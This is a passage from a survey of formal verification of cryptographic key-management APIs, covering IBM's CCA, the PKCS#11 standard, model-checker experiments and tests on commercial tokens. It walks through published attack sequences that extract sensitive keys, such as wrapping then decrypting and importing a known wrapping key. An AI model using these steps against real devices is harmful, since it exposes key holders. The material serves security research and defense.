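The CCA became a standard test for programs that look for composite violations. In *Robbing the Bank with a Theorem Prover*, Youn, Adida and colleagues (2005) used OTTER, a program that derives consequences from logical statements. They wrote each command as a rule of the form "if the caller knows these inputs, the caller can learn this output". They added the statement that the caller never learns a given secret. If OTTER derived a contradiction, the steps of its proof described the attack. The method suits these devices because a caller never loses knowledge, just as a proved statement stays proved.

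The main difficulty was the number of useless statements OTTER could derive. A caller can encrypt a value, encrypt the result and continue forever, and can write the same exclusive-or in many orders. With a plain model of the CCA, OTTER never produced an answer. Youn and colleagues then barred it from encrypting or combining values that were already encrypted. With that restriction, OTTER took 28 seconds to find a known attack in a model of six commands.

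Next they made OTTER rewrite equivalent expressions in one standard form. This reduced the number of statements from 5.5 million to about 890,000, but OTTER no longer found the attack, because some rules did not match the rewritten expressions. After they fixed this and let OTTER also search backward from the secret, it found the attack in 0.2 seconds. It also found an attack they had not set out to model, which revealed the PIN key itself. Researchers already knew of this attack.

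The middle result shows that a search can find nothing even when an attack exists, because a shortcut in the program had hidden one. Youn and colleagues also chose to assume in their model that nobody could find a key by trying all the possibilities. Their program could therefore rediscover the changes of key type, but not the attack that Clayton and Bond had carried out in 2001.

IBM had recommended three fixes to prevent changes of key type, but it was unclear which of them a bank needed to apply. *Automatic Analysis of the Security of XOR-Based Key Management Schemes* (Cortier, Keighren and Steel, 2007) checked each one with a model checker called CL-AtSe.

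IBM's first recommendation was to send the transport key encrypted under the receiving device's public key, so that no officer would handle a share of it. But anyone can encrypt with a public key, and the CCA manual gave the required format. CL-AtSe quickly found that an insider could invent an exporter key, load it this way and export the bank's PIN key under it. As with the Visa module's zero key, the attacker put a known value in place of a secret one. IBM conceded the point and said it would change the documentation, but argued that the attack needed an insider and that the weakness was inherent in public-key schemes. Cortier and colleagues suggested that no single person should have access to both the command that loads keys this way and the ordinary import command.

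IBM also recommended dividing the work among five roles, but allowed one person to both distribute the key shares and enter the first one. That person would see every share and could work out the transport key, then use it to decrypt the PIN key in transit. CL-AtSe found no attack when different people held these two roles. It also found none under IBM's remaining recommendation, that no one involved in the transfer be able to alter the transport key.

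CL-AtSe could explore only short sequences, often of just three commands, and one such check took 47 minutes. To cover sequences of any length, Cortier and colleagues proved that, for command sets like the CCA's, an attacker who can obtain a secret at all can do so without ever encrypting something that is already encrypted. This leaves a finite number of values to check. From 13 basic keys and types, an attacker can make 2¹³ = 8,192 exclusive-or combinations. Encrypting each of these under each of the others gives about 67 million more values.

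A program can therefore keep applying every command to the values it has until no new ones appear, as Bond and Anderson's program did with the Visa module's key types. If no secret has appeared by then, no sequence of those commands can reveal one. Cortier and colleagues' program took at most about 12 seconds to show that a configuration was safe. In their model, any one of the three recommendations, once adjusted, was enough to protect the keys.

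This was the first proof for the repaired CCA that covered sequences of any length. However, the model reduced the roughly 150 commands to a handful of key-management rules, and it too assumed unbreakable encryption. The analysis was also hard to reproduce with general-purpose tools. González-Burgueño, Santiago and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of the IBM CCA Security API Protocols in Maude-NPA*, found the original attack with such a tool. For several of the repaired versions, they had to specify which branches of the search it should ignore, and the search still did not finish for two of IBM's roles.

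### Two new commands in 2005

Version 2.5 of the CCA added two commands for sending keys and PINs to bank cards with chips. The commands had to be flexible because manufacturers used different message layouts. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) describes how the commands worked. The caller supplied a message of up to 4,096 bytes and chose a position in it. The device inserted the secret key or PIN there, encrypted the whole message under a key reserved for this purpose and returned the result, so the caller never saw the secret unencrypted.

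But the caller chose everything else in the message. The device encrypted messages in blocks of eight bytes, so the caller could discard the block that contained the secret and keep the rest. The rest was text the caller had chosen, encrypted under the key that the customer's card trusted. A dishonest programmer could use it to forge a message from the bank and, for example, install a known key on the card.

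The caller could also learn the secret itself. As with the decimalisation table, the attack split one infeasible search into a series of small ones. The caller could choose the position so that one byte of the secret fell in a block whose other bytes were known. That byte has only 256 possible values, so the caller could have the device encrypt all 256 versions of the block and see which one matched. Repeating this for each byte of a 16-byte triple-DES key would take about 4,096 trials, compared with up to 2¹¹² for a search of the whole key.

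Adida and colleagues worked from IBM's documentation. The forgery required only the documented behaviour. Extracting secrets also required the device to accept any position in the message, and the documentation listed no restriction on the position.

The older commands used data keys to encrypt text chosen by the caller and separate exporter keys to encrypt other keys. Clayton and Bond needed an extra search in 2001 because they could not use an exporter key to encrypt text of their choice. The new commands used one key for both jobs, which exposed any exportable key in the device, including keys unrelated to chip cards.

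A safety argument for a set of commands therefore lapses when someone adds another. Cortier and colleagues' proof concerned version 2.41, and their model did not include the two messaging commands. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a device that runs version 2.5. An attack on a small command set also works on a larger one, because the attacker can ignore the extra commands. A proof of safety does not carry over in the same way, because the output of a new command may be useful input to any of the old ones. The designer has to check the whole set again, even if none of the old commands has changed. (Removing a command is safe in this respect, since it gives the caller no new sequences.)

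Rerunning the check may take only seconds, but the model may need more work first. Youn's and Cortier's models both treated encryption as an indivisible step. If the two messaging commands had been added without changing that, the check would have missed the attacks, which depend on how the device encrypts a message block by block.

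## Model checking the PKCS#11 standard

PKCS#11 is a public standard that many manufacturers follow, whereas the Visa module's command set and IBM's CCA each belonged to one company. A composite violation in the standard's design can therefore appear in devices that otherwise have little in common. PKCS#11 keys also have attributes that a caller can switch on and off during use, and most earlier search programs handled these changes badly.

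### The standard and its promise

The company RSA proposed PKCS#11 in 1995 so that applications could work with any maker's cryptographic device, from a smart card to a hardware security module. The standards body OASIS took it over in 2012 (Busi, Focardi and colleagues, *Automated Analysis of Key Management Policies*, 2025). In May, OASIS (2026) expected to approve version 3.2 soon. The "device" can even be a program running on a server, according to OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025).

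In *On the Security of PKCS #11*, Clulow (2003) noted that the standard's designers wanted a common interface and did not intend to provide general security services. But many companies had adopted the standard as the API for their own devices, and Clulow asked whether it was suitable for that use.

To use a device, a program opens a session and logs in with a PIN. A security officer sets up the device and the PINs, and normal users work with the keys. The program refers to each key by a handle, and each key has attributes. The attributes *encrypt*, *decrypt*, *wrap* and *unwrap* permit the operations they name. A *sensitive* key must never leave the device unencrypted, and an *extractable* key may leave it wrapped, meaning encrypted under another key. A key that needs a backup copy usually has both of these attributes.

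The designers knew that a PIN is weak protection, and the standard describes how a rogue program or a doctored device driver could steal the PIN and send its own commands. It then asserts that no such attack can compromise a sensitive key, "since a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". Read as a policy, this means that no caller can learn a sensitive key's value, whatever commands it sends. But the quoted reason shows only that nobody can switch off the key's "sensitive" attribute, and a key can leak while that attribute stays on.

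### What Clulow found

Clulow showed that permitted commands are enough to break this policy. The simplest attack takes two calls and a key that has both *wrap* and *decrypt*. In the earlier toy cipher, a firm wrapped its payroll key, 6042, under the transport key, 7, and got 3719. A caller who knows neither key can have the device do the same by giving it the keys' handles. The caller then sends 3719 back as an encrypted message and asks the device to decrypt it with the transport key. Nothing in 3719 marks it as a key, so the device returns the payroll key, 6042.

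Forbidding any key to have both attributes does not prevent the attack, because a wrapped key in PKCS#11 carries no record of its attributes. As Clulow pointed out, a caller can import the same wrapped key twice, then use one copy for wrapping and the other for decrypting. IBM's control vectors did tie a key's type to its encryption, although one officer could tamper with the result. Busi and colleagues report that researchers proposed wrapping the attributes together with the key, but that the proposal never entered the standard. That may be changing, because a draft of version 3.2 that Bong (2025) submitted to OASIS includes a function called C_UnwrapKeyAuthenticated.

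Public keys gave callers another way to extract secret keys, which CL-AtSe later found in IBM's repaired CCA as well. A caller can choose a key, encrypt it under the device's public key and have the device unwrap it, then have the device wrap other keys under this known key. Clulow called this a Trojan wrapped key. In the version of PKCS#11 that Clulow studied, a caller could also give the device their own public key and have it wrap a secret key under that.

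Clulow did not think these attacks contradicted the promise, because they work only on extractable keys, and Clulow took the promise to cover only keys that are both sensitive and unextractable. As worded, though, the promise is that sensitive keys cannot leave the device in plaintext, and the two-call sequence extracts a sensitive key in plaintext.

In Clulow's view, two other attacks did contradict the promise. Both use a command that makes a new key by XORing an existing key with data the caller chooses. In the first, the caller makes 65,536 variants of a key and searches for all of them at once, as in the attack on the Prism module. The second works on triple-DES keys with three parts. The caller makes a second key that differs from the original only in one outer part, encrypts a message with one key and decrypts the result with the other. The two parts that the keys share cancel out,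 so the caller can search for the outer part alone. Even a user with read-only access could do this by first making a copy of the key that the device treats as writable.

Clulow thought that manufacturers could prevent some of the attacks, for example by refusing conflicting attributes, but that others required changes to the standard. Unlike the bank modules, PKCS#11 also did not require two people for sensitive jobs, so one dishonest security officer could reset a user's PIN and log in as that user.

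### Rules for knowledge and attributes

Manufacturers responded by restricting the interface or adding their own features, and outsiders often could not find out exactly what they had changed. In *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (2008), Delaune, Kremer and Steel investigated which combinations of restrictions are enough. They modelled the core of the 392-page specification, covering the commands that create, wrap, unwrap and use keys, and those that change attributes.

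Each state of the model records what the attacker knows. The term h(n₁, k₁) stands for a handle, labelled n₁, to the key k₁. The handle does not reveal k₁. The term senc(k₁, k₂) stands for k₁ encrypted under k₂. The state also records which attributes are on or off for each handle. Because attributes belong to the handle, two handles to the same key can have different attribute settings.

Every command is a rule of the form

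T; L → T′; L′

If the attacker knows all the terms in T, and the attributes meet the conditions in L, the attacker learns the terms in T′ and the attributes change as L′ specifies. Three of the rules are:

- Wrap: h(x₁, y₁), h(x₂, y₂); wrap(x₁), extract(x₂) → senc(y₂, y₁)
- Decrypt: h(x₁, y₁), senc(y₂, y₁); decrypt(x₁) → y₂
- Set wrap: h(x₁, y₁); ¬wrap(x₁) → wrap(x₁)

Here x stands for any handle label and y for any key. Under the first rule, a caller who has one handle with *wrap* on and another with *extract* on (the model's name for *extractable*) can get the second handle's key encrypted under the first's. The third rule turns *wrap* on for a handle where it was off, and the sign ¬ means "off". Some rules also create new things, as when unwrapping a key produces a handle with a label that no earlier handle had. The new handle's *extract* attribute is on, and its others are off until the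 caller changes them.

The model uses the Dolev-Yao attacker, an idealised attacker named after the two people who described it in 1983 and widely used to analyse security protocols. It can take over users' sessions and send any commands in any order, with any terms it knows. It can also encrypt and decrypt on its own computer. But it cannot guess a key or exploit a weakness in a cipher, so senc(k₁, k₂) is useless to it without k₂ or a device that will decrypt with k₂. The model therefore overstates a real attacker's control over the device and understates what a real attacker can do with a fast computer.

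A state is forbidden if the attacker knows both h(x, y) and y for some handle x with *sensitive* on. Any sequence of rules that leads from the starting state to a forbidden state is an attack. If no forbidden state is reachable, the sensitive keys are secret in the model.

### The two calls in the model

The two-call sequence begins with an attacker who knows two handles:

S₀ = {h(n₁, k₁), h(n₂, k₂)}

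The target is k₁, whose handle has *sensitive* and *extract* on. The handle of k₂ has *wrap* and *decrypt* on. All other attributes are off.

The wrap rule applies with n₂ and k₂ in place of x₁ and y₁, and n₁ and k₁ in place of x₂ and y₂. The attacker knows both handles, *wrap* is on for n₂, and *extract* is on for n₁, so every condition holds and the attacker learns senc(k₁, k₂).

The decrypt rule requires a handle with *decrypt* on and something encrypted under its key. The attacker now has both, in h(n₂, k₂) and senc(k₁, k₂), and learns k₁:

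S₂ = {h(n₁, k₁), h(n₂, k₂), senc(k₁, k₂), k₁}

This state is forbidden because the attacker knows both k₁ and a handle to it with *sensitive* on. Neither call changed an attribute, so the key remained sensitive, as the standard promised.

### Attributes that a caller can switch off

The attack still works if the device refuses to turn on *decrypt* for a handle while *wrap* is on, and vice versa. The caller turns on *wrap*, wraps the target key, turns *wrap* off, turns on *decrypt* and decrypts the result. To prevent this, the device also has to make both attributes sticky, meaning that nobody can turn them off once they are on.

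Such attributes also make it harder for a program to search for attacks. In the models of the CCA, the caller's knowledge only grew, so a program could keep adding values until no new ones appeared. In PKCS#11, one step can rule out another. If *wrap* and *decrypt* are sticky and conflict, a caller who turns on *wrap* for a handle can never decrypt with that handle.

A program that collected everything achievable would record that the caller can turn on *wrap* and can turn on *decrypt*, then combine the two and report an attack that the device prevents. Delaune and colleagues found this fault in an earlier model of PKCS#11 by Youn, and a later model by Tsalapati simplified attributes in the same way. Both models also allowed only one handle per key, so they missed attacks that use two copies of a key.

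To avoid reporting false attacks, the program has to track which attributes are on together. With three keys and two handles for each, the four attributes that permit operations can be on or off in 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, and the attacker's knowledge can differ in each. The caller can also turn an attribute on and off indefinitely, so the program has to recognize states it has already visited. Steel and Carbone had tried an existing protocol-analysis tool that handled such changes correctly, but they had to limit the number of commands, and the tool slowed down rapidly as they raised the limit.

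Delaune and colleagues limited the number of keys and handles instead. With three keys and two handles for each, the attacker can learn at most three keys, six handles and nine encryptions of one key under another. A script created a variable for each of these 18 terms, which is true if the attacker knows the term, and a variable for each attribute of each handle. They then used NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker, to check whether the resulting model could reach a forbidden state. They didn't need to limit the number of commands the attacker could send, because the model has finitely many states and any long enough sequence of commands must repeat one.

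### Ten experiments

The first experiments had three keys. The device held the sensitive key, k₁, and another key, k₂. The attacker had handles to both but did not know their values. The attacker's own key, k₃, was outside the device. Delaune and colleagues started with only the restrictions in the standard and added another each time NuSMV found an attack.

| Experiment | Change to the model | Keys and handles | Result | Time |
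|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard's own restrictions only | 3 keys, 2 handles each | Wrap, then decrypt | 4.5 s |
| 2 | *Wrap* and *decrypt* conflict | Same | Encrypt, then unwrap | 7.6 s |
| 3 | *Encrypt* and *unwrap* conflict | Same | Second copy of a wrapping key | 1.9 s |
| 4 | *Wrap* and *unwrap* conflict | 3 keys, 4 handles each | No attack | 1 min 1 s |
| 5 | Public-key pairs added | 3 keys, 2 handles each; 2 pairs, 1 handle each | Trojan wrapped key | 10 min 30 s |
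| 6 | Trusted keys added | Same | Attack on the trusted key | 3 min 28 s |
| 7 | Trusted key protected too | Same | No attack | 1 min 21 s |
| 8 | Device's key pair made trusted and protected | Same | No attack | 1 min 21 s |
| 9 | Conflicts from experiment 4, with weaknesses of DES | 3 keys, 1 handle each | Short key wraps a long one | 3 s |
| 10 | Short keys may not wrap long ones | Same | Halves of a key imported separately | 5 s |

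The first run found Clulow's two-call sequence. For the second, Delaune and colleagues made *wrap* and *decrypt* conflict and made both sticky. NuSMV then found a previously unpublished attack. The attacker has the device encrypt k₃, a value the attacker knows, under k₂ as an ordinary message, and then unwrap the result as a key. The attacker turns on *wrap* for this new key, has the device wrap k₁ under it, and decrypts the result outside the device to get k₁. This reverses the first attack, which treated a key as a message.

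When the rules also barred a handle from having both *encrypt* and *unwrap*, model checking found another new attack, of a type that Clulow had discussed. The attacker wraps k₂ under itself and unwraps the result, which gives a second handle to k₂ with *decrypt* on. The attacker then wraps k₁ using the first handle and decrypts the result using the second. A check on each handle alone cannot catch this, because each obeys the rule against combining *wrap* and *decrypt*, even though the two handles together allow k₂ to be used for both.

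When *wrap* and *unwrap* were also treated as conflicting attributes, NuSMV found no attack, even with four handles per key. But under this restriction, a handle that wraps a key for backup can no longer unwrap it. Delaune and colleagues warn that a fix that suits one use of PKCS#11 may disable something vital to another.

Adding two public-key pairs, one in the device and one belonging to the attacker, then made an attack possible again. NuSMV found Clulow's Trojan wrapped key attack, and that search took the longest of the ten.

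Version 2.20 of the standard had introduced trusted keys to improve security. Only the security officer can mark a key as trusted, and the device will wrap a key that has the attribute *wrap with trusted* only under a trusted key. Delaune and colleagues gave k₁ this attribute and made k₂ trusted, but k₂ did not have the attribute. The attacker used the public-key pair to import a key of known value, had the device wrap k₂ under it, and so learned k₂. The attacker then had the device wrap k₁ under k₂, which the rules allowed because k₂ was trusted.

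In experiment 7, Delaune and colleagues turned on *wrap with trusted* for k₂ too, and NuSMV found no attack. It also found none in experiment 8, where they gave the device's public-key pair both trusted attributes. They concluded that a secure configuration of the models they studied needs all three conflicts and the trusted-key mechanism, and that every trusted key must have the same protection as the keys it wraps.

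The last two experiments returned to the configuration with three conflicts and no trusted keys, but modeled real ciphers more closely. The attacker could now find a short DES key by trying every possibility, and the device encrypted the halves of a long key separately. NuSMV found that the attacker could have the device wrap a long key under a short one and then search for the short one. After Delaune and colleagues prohibited that, NuSMV found that the attacker could import the two halves of a long key as separate short keys, much as Clayton and Bond had exploited separable halves in the CCA.

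### Attacks outside the model

The three conflicts were sufficient in experiment 4, but in experiment 9 the model checker found an attack against them in three seconds. Both experiments used the same rules about attributes, but experiment 9 modelled the cipher differently. The earlier result had therefore depended on an assumption about keys and encryption that a device using DES would not meet.

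Experiment 4 also assumed that the device decrypts only values produced by encrypting with the right key. A real device may decrypt any bit string of the right length and return the result. Delaune and colleagues note that if their model had represented decryption more explicitly, an attack similar to the Trojan wrapped key would have appeared in experiment 4, even without public keys. They left that extension for later work.

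They also left out the command that derives one key from another. Clulow's search over many related keys and the attack on three-part triple-DES keys both depend on that command, so a finding of "no attack" in experiments 4, 7 and 8 does not rule out either of them. In Clulow's view, these were the two attacks that broke the standard's guarantee even for unextractable keys.

Some weaknesses lie below the level of terms and keys. OASIS's guide to version 3.2 has a section on padding oracle attacks, in which an attacker learns about an encrypted message from how a device responds to altered copies of it. The model leaves out error messages, timing and the internal format of messages, so it could not have revealed such an attack. Similarly, the early models of the CCA could not have revealed the block-by-block attack on the messaging commands.

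A model checker also checks only the properties it is given. All ten experiments tested whether the attacker could learn a sensitive key. *Formal Analysis of Key Integrity in PKCS#11* (Falcone and Focardi, 2010) extended the model to an attacker who overwrites a stored key. An honest user may then protect messages with a key the attacker chose, even though none of the original keys has been revealed. This violates a different policy, which had to be checked with a separate query.

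The results were still useful in practice. *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11 and Proprietary Extensions* (Delaune, Kremer and Steel, 2010) applied this method to changes that the manufacturers nCipher and Eracom had made to address the standard's faults. Other researchers later adapted the method to test real tokens.

### Why the number of keys had to be limited

The safe results in experiments 7 and 8 cover three ordinary keys with two handles each and two key pairs with one handle each. The search could have missed an attack that needed a fourth key or a third handle. Delaune and colleagues could not just raise the limits, because those models already had 128 variables and adding handles often made a model too large for their server's 4 gigabytes of memory.

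More memory would have allowed higher limits, but no computer could have removed them, because the attacker can build longer and longer terms by encrypting encryptions, and can create more and more keys. Delaune and colleagues dealt with the long terms by sorting terms into categories such as keys, handles and encrypted values. They proved that if an attack exists, there is one in which every term has the expected category. In such an attack, the encryption commands are applied only to keys and not to values already encrypted, so the terms cannot keep growing. Cortier and colleagues had used a similar argument for the CCA.

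An unlimited supply of new keys is a harder problem because it makes secrecy undecidable for rules of this general form, so no program can always stop with the right answer. This follows from existing proofs for network protocols, which encode a puzzle about matching strings that no algorithm can solve in every case. If the number of keys and handles is fixed, there are finitely many states, and a program can check them all given enough time and memory.

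Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had already proved a similar result about access control in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). In their model, a table has a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists rights, such as the right to read or own the file. A command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys a user or object. Suppose Sam owns a file, lets Joe read it, and wants to know whether any sequence of commands could then pass that right to someone else. Harrison and colleagues call a system safe for a right if no sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacked it.

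They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof uses a set of access-control commands that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a user in the table. The user's rights over itself record the symbol in the cell and, if the machine is currently at that cell, the machine's state. Each user owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. One command carries out one step of the machine, and when the machine reaches a cell that has no user yet, a command creates one.

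A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can predict for every access-control system whether the right will leak. Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can decide safety from every starting table.

One can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, since it only obliges them to consider restricted or individual cases. They identified one restricted case in which an algorithm can always decide safety, where every command makes a single change to the table. But they did not consider such systems realistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

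They also pointed out that one can show that one of these single-change systems is unsafe by listing the commands that leak the right, and that the list need not be long. But they thought that probably no method of proof could guarantee a short demonstration that such a system is safe.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the analysis of single-change systems. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that they could ignore commands that delete rights when looking for a leak. But under their definition, a right leaks whenever it enters a cell that did not contain it immediately before, so deleting a right can make a later leak possible. Several textbooks had reproduced the faulty proof. Tripunitara and Li gave a correct proof of the same conclusion. The early models of PKCS#11 made a related mistake by letting attributes persist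 after a caller had turned them off.

Safety is also decidable if no command can create users or objects. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is then complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the size of the table. Delaune and colleagues similarly removed the commands that generate keys, and instead gave the attacker handles at the start to all the keys it could have had the device generate. This made the question decidable, but the models could quickly become too large for the computer to check.

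Safety is much easier to decide under some restrictions. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* contrasts the 1976 theorem with a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. The designer's choice of what commands can do therefore affects both whether they are safe and whether anyone can check that.

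One useful restriction on PKCS#11 is to stop keys from changing roles. *Analysing PKCS#11 key management APIs with unbounded fresh data* (2009) showed that when an API has a certain kind of well-designed attribute policy, an analyst can treat attributes as fixed. That made it possible to extend the 2008 results to any number of new keys.

Another option is to put no limit on the number of keys and accept that the program may never finish. In *Automated Backward Analysis of PKCS#11 v2.20* (2015), Künnemann used Tamarin, a tool that searches backward from a forbidden result. If Tamarin finishes, its answer covers any number of keys. Künnemann had to supply ten lemmas, intermediate statements that cut off branches of the search, and six of them needed some guidance by hand unless Tamarin had a search strategy written for that model. In 2025, Busi and colleagues still needed carefully written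 lemmas to specify where encrypted values could have come from, though they outlined a general way to derive these lemmas from the policy.

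## Tests on real devices and configurations proved safe

The models of PKCS#11 describe the standard, but manufacturers implement different parts of it and add their own restrictions, so an attack that works in a model may fail on a device. A device may also have faults that no model of the standard contains. Researchers had to test the devices to learn which attacks worked in practice.

### How Tookan tested a token

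Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel built a tool called Tookan for this purpose and described it in *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (2010). They tried it on commercial security tokens, which are USB sticks and smart cards that store keys and accept PKCS#11 commands.

Tookan first sent commands to a token to determine which functions it supported and which restrictions it applied. It then built a model of that token from the replies, using an extended version of the rules that Delaune, Kremer and Steel had written in 2008. A model checker, SATMC, searched the model for a sequence of commands that would reveal a sensitive key. When SATMC found a sequence, Tookan ran it on the token to test whether it revealed the key.

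The last step, trying the attack on the real token, removed false alarms. A simplified model can produce an attack that the real device blocks, as the early models of PKCS#11 attributes did, but an attack that extracts the key from the token is real. When SATMC found no attack, there was no comparable test to confirm that the token was safe. Tookan might have missed some of the token's behaviour, and its models covered only a limited number of keys.

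The 2010 paper reports tests on 17 tokens. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had "severely restricted functionality". In a talk with the same title the following February, Steel (2011) reported 18 tokens, ten vulnerable and eight restricted.

### Composite violations and plain disobedience

These totals combine two different kinds of failure. On some tokens, Tookan extracted a key with a composite violation, such as wrapping the key and then decrypting the result. Other tokens returned a sensitive key in response to a single call requesting its value, although the PKCS#11 standard requires the device to return an error.

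Ten of the 18 tokens were vulnerable, and the project page of secgroup, a research group at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, lists the first flaw that Tookan found on each. On seven, a program could directly read a key that the standard required the token to protect. On the other three, a program could obtain a key by wrapping it and then decrypting the result. The seven may also have had composite violations like this one, since the page records several weaknesses for many tokens and all five of its listed types for one USB token. The group also tested two software products, a simulator of an Eracom HSM and IBM's openCryptoki, and both were vulnerable to wrapping and decryption.

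SATMC also found a simpler variant of the attack that had not appeared in the literature on PKCS#11. Almost all the tokens let a caller import an unencrypted key. The caller could therefore import a wrapping key whose value it knew, have the token wrap a sensitive key under it, and decrypt the result on another computer. Forbidding the token to decrypt with its wrapping keys would not prevent this, because the token does not do the decryption.

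Every token that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable to some attack. The eight tokens that resisted could not wrap such keys, so their owners could not back up or move those keys through PKCS#11. The secgroup page lists six functions, including secret-key and public-key cryptography, and each resistant token supported between two and four of them. According to its specification, one of the eight should have supported secret-key cryptography, but the unit the group tested could not use it, possibly because of a hardware fault.

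The group informed manufacturers at least five months before publication. According to Steel, some registered the vulnerability publicly and announced a programme of patches, while others did not respond at all. Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues warn in *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!* that variations on a known attack can get around a manufacturer's fix. They suggest adding the fix to the model and running the search again.

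### A search across three interfaces

Whether a key is safe depends on the other keys in the device and what each may do, so adding a key or changing a permission creates a new configuration to check. Biehl and Künnemann (2024) ran such checks in *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*, using an extended version of ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols without limiting the number of keys. They covered PKCS#11; the Web Cryptography API, which browsers offer to web pages; and the YubiHSM2, a hardware module with its own command set.

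| Interface | Configurations | Keys stored | Time to find an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Cryptography API | 6 | 1 to 12 | 1 min 33 s to 5 min 10 s |
| PKCS#11 | 5 | 2 to 12 | Under 0.04 s |
| YubiHSM2 | 7 | 2 to 12 | 1 to 40 s |

ProVerif found an attack in all 18 configurations, taking at most about five minutes for each, and every attack worked when Biehl and Künnemann ran it. They had designed each configuration to contain a vulnerable key, so the results show how fast the search is, not how often companies make such mistakes. Writing the models took an undergraduate about two months.

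In the Web Cryptography API, a key's safety depended on one attribute. A caller could always extract a key marked as extractable, and a key without the mark could not leave even in wrapped form. Users of that interface therefore had the same choice as the buyers of the tokens, between a key they could back up and a key they could protect. (The interface has no stated security goals, and it also has a command that exports extractable keys openly.)

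When the YubiHSM2 wraps a key, it includes the key's permissions and protects them against alteration. It can also distinguish a wrapped key from other encrypted data. Its encryption and decryption commands therefore cannot unwrap a key or forge a wrapped one. The remaining attacks all required a wrapping key whose value the attacker already knew. In one configuration, an attacker with restricted permissions could use such a key to gain wider ones.

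The YubiHSM2's permissions are detailed enough that such a mistake is hard to spot by inspection. Each key has a list of what it may do, and some keys have a second list of the permissions they may pass on. The search took 40 seconds when the attacker's session had every permission, and 8 seconds for a restricted session on a device with 12 keys. Extra permissions lengthened the search more than extra keys did.

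### Fixed key templates

Bortolozzo and colleagues also proposed a safe way to configure PKCS#11 that needed no new cryptography, and built it into a software token. In their configuration, each key gets one of three fixed sets of attributes, or templates, when it enters the device. Künnemann lists them:

- A newly generated key may wrap and unwrap other keys.
- Or a newly generated key may encrypt and decrypt data.
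- An imported key may unwrap other keys and encrypt data, but may not wrap or decrypt.

The third template does not let an imported key wrap or decrypt, because the device cannot determine whether that key is a copy of a wrapping key or of a data key. If imported keys could do either, Clulow's attack would work again, using two copies of one key.

The drawback affects anyone who moves or restores a key. Suppose an office in Oslo generates a key for its payroll files and sends a wrapped copy to an office in Bergen. Bergen can use the copy to encrypt files for Oslo but not to decrypt any. If Oslo's device breaks and the office restores the key from a backup, the restored key cannot decrypt the old payroll files either.

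Tookan found no attack on this configuration, but nobody had formally proved it secure when Stanley-Oakes (2018) examined it in *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes*. Tookan had checked only whether an attacker could learn a key that the device had generated. Stanley-Oakes set a higher standard, requiring that data encrypted or signed through the device be as safe as if each cipher were used on its own, even against an attacker who obtains some of the keys during the attack.

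The original templates do not meet this standard, because an attacker can still plant a known key by having the device encrypt it as data and then unwrap it. The attacker can then read anything an honest program encrypts with that key. A search for leaked keys misses this attack because no original key has leaked.

Stanley-Oakes closed this gap by forbidding the device to encrypt a secret key as if it were data. A second change prevents keys from encrypting one another in a loop, a case the usual definitions of secure encryption do not cover. It designates some wrapping keys as trusted. These can never leave the device through wrapping, and only they may wrap the others. Stanley-Oakes proved the configuration secure with both changes and extended it to public-key encryption and digital signatures.

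The proof shows that an attacker who defeats the device must also defeat one of the ciphers it uses. If the device holds at most *n* keys, the attacker's advantage, a measure of how much better the attacker does than someone guessing, is at most

*n*[(8*n*² + 4*n* + 1)ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄]

Here ε₁ is the greatest advantage any attacker can have in breaking the secrecy of the secret-key cipher, and ε₂ is the greatest advantage in forging its messages. The last two terms refer to public-key encryption and signatures. For 1,000 keys, the formula multiplies ε₁ by about 8 billion, so the guarantee means little unless ε₁ is extremely small. Stanley-Oakes called the bound "far from tight" and left open whether a better one is possible.

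The proof holds only if the wrapping method detects tampering and the device never mixes up secret, private and public keys. Users also need a secure way to share their first wrapping keys and a way to confirm that a public key is genuine. They can no longer change a key's attributes or wrap keys under public keys. Private keys used for decryption cannot leave the device, and imported secret keys cannot be used to decrypt.

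Extending a safe configuration can easily make it unsafe, as happened with Caml Crush, an existing program that sits between applications and an insecure PKCS#11 device and rejects dangerous calls. Its developers adopted the three templates but also allowed keys to compute message authentication codes, short tags that reveal whether a message has changed. Stanley-Oakes found that a caller could generate an encryption key, wrap it and import it again as a key for making tags. Some encryption and tagging methods are secure separately but completely insecure when they share a key, so Caml Crush was safe only with methods that can safely share one.

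Better filtering rules could not have enforced Stanley-Oakes's own configuration either. Whether the device may import a wrapped key sometimes depends on its contents, and a filter has access only to the encrypted form. The check has to happen after decryption but before the caller receives a handle to the new key.

Künnemann's 2015 proof in Tamarin covered a configuration with a different trade-off. Wrapping keys can wrap only keys for encrypting data, so every imported key has that role and the device can restore it in full. Oslo could read its old payroll files after restoring the backup. But it could not use PKCS#11 to back up the wrapping key, and the backup would be useless without that key.

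### Wrapping a key with its permissions

Both compromises are needed because a wrapped key has no trustworthy label. In *How to wrap it up*, Dax, Künnemann and colleagues (2019) proposed adding one. They used authenticated encryption with associated data, which encrypts a message, leaves its label unencrypted, and makes decryption fail if anyone changes the label.

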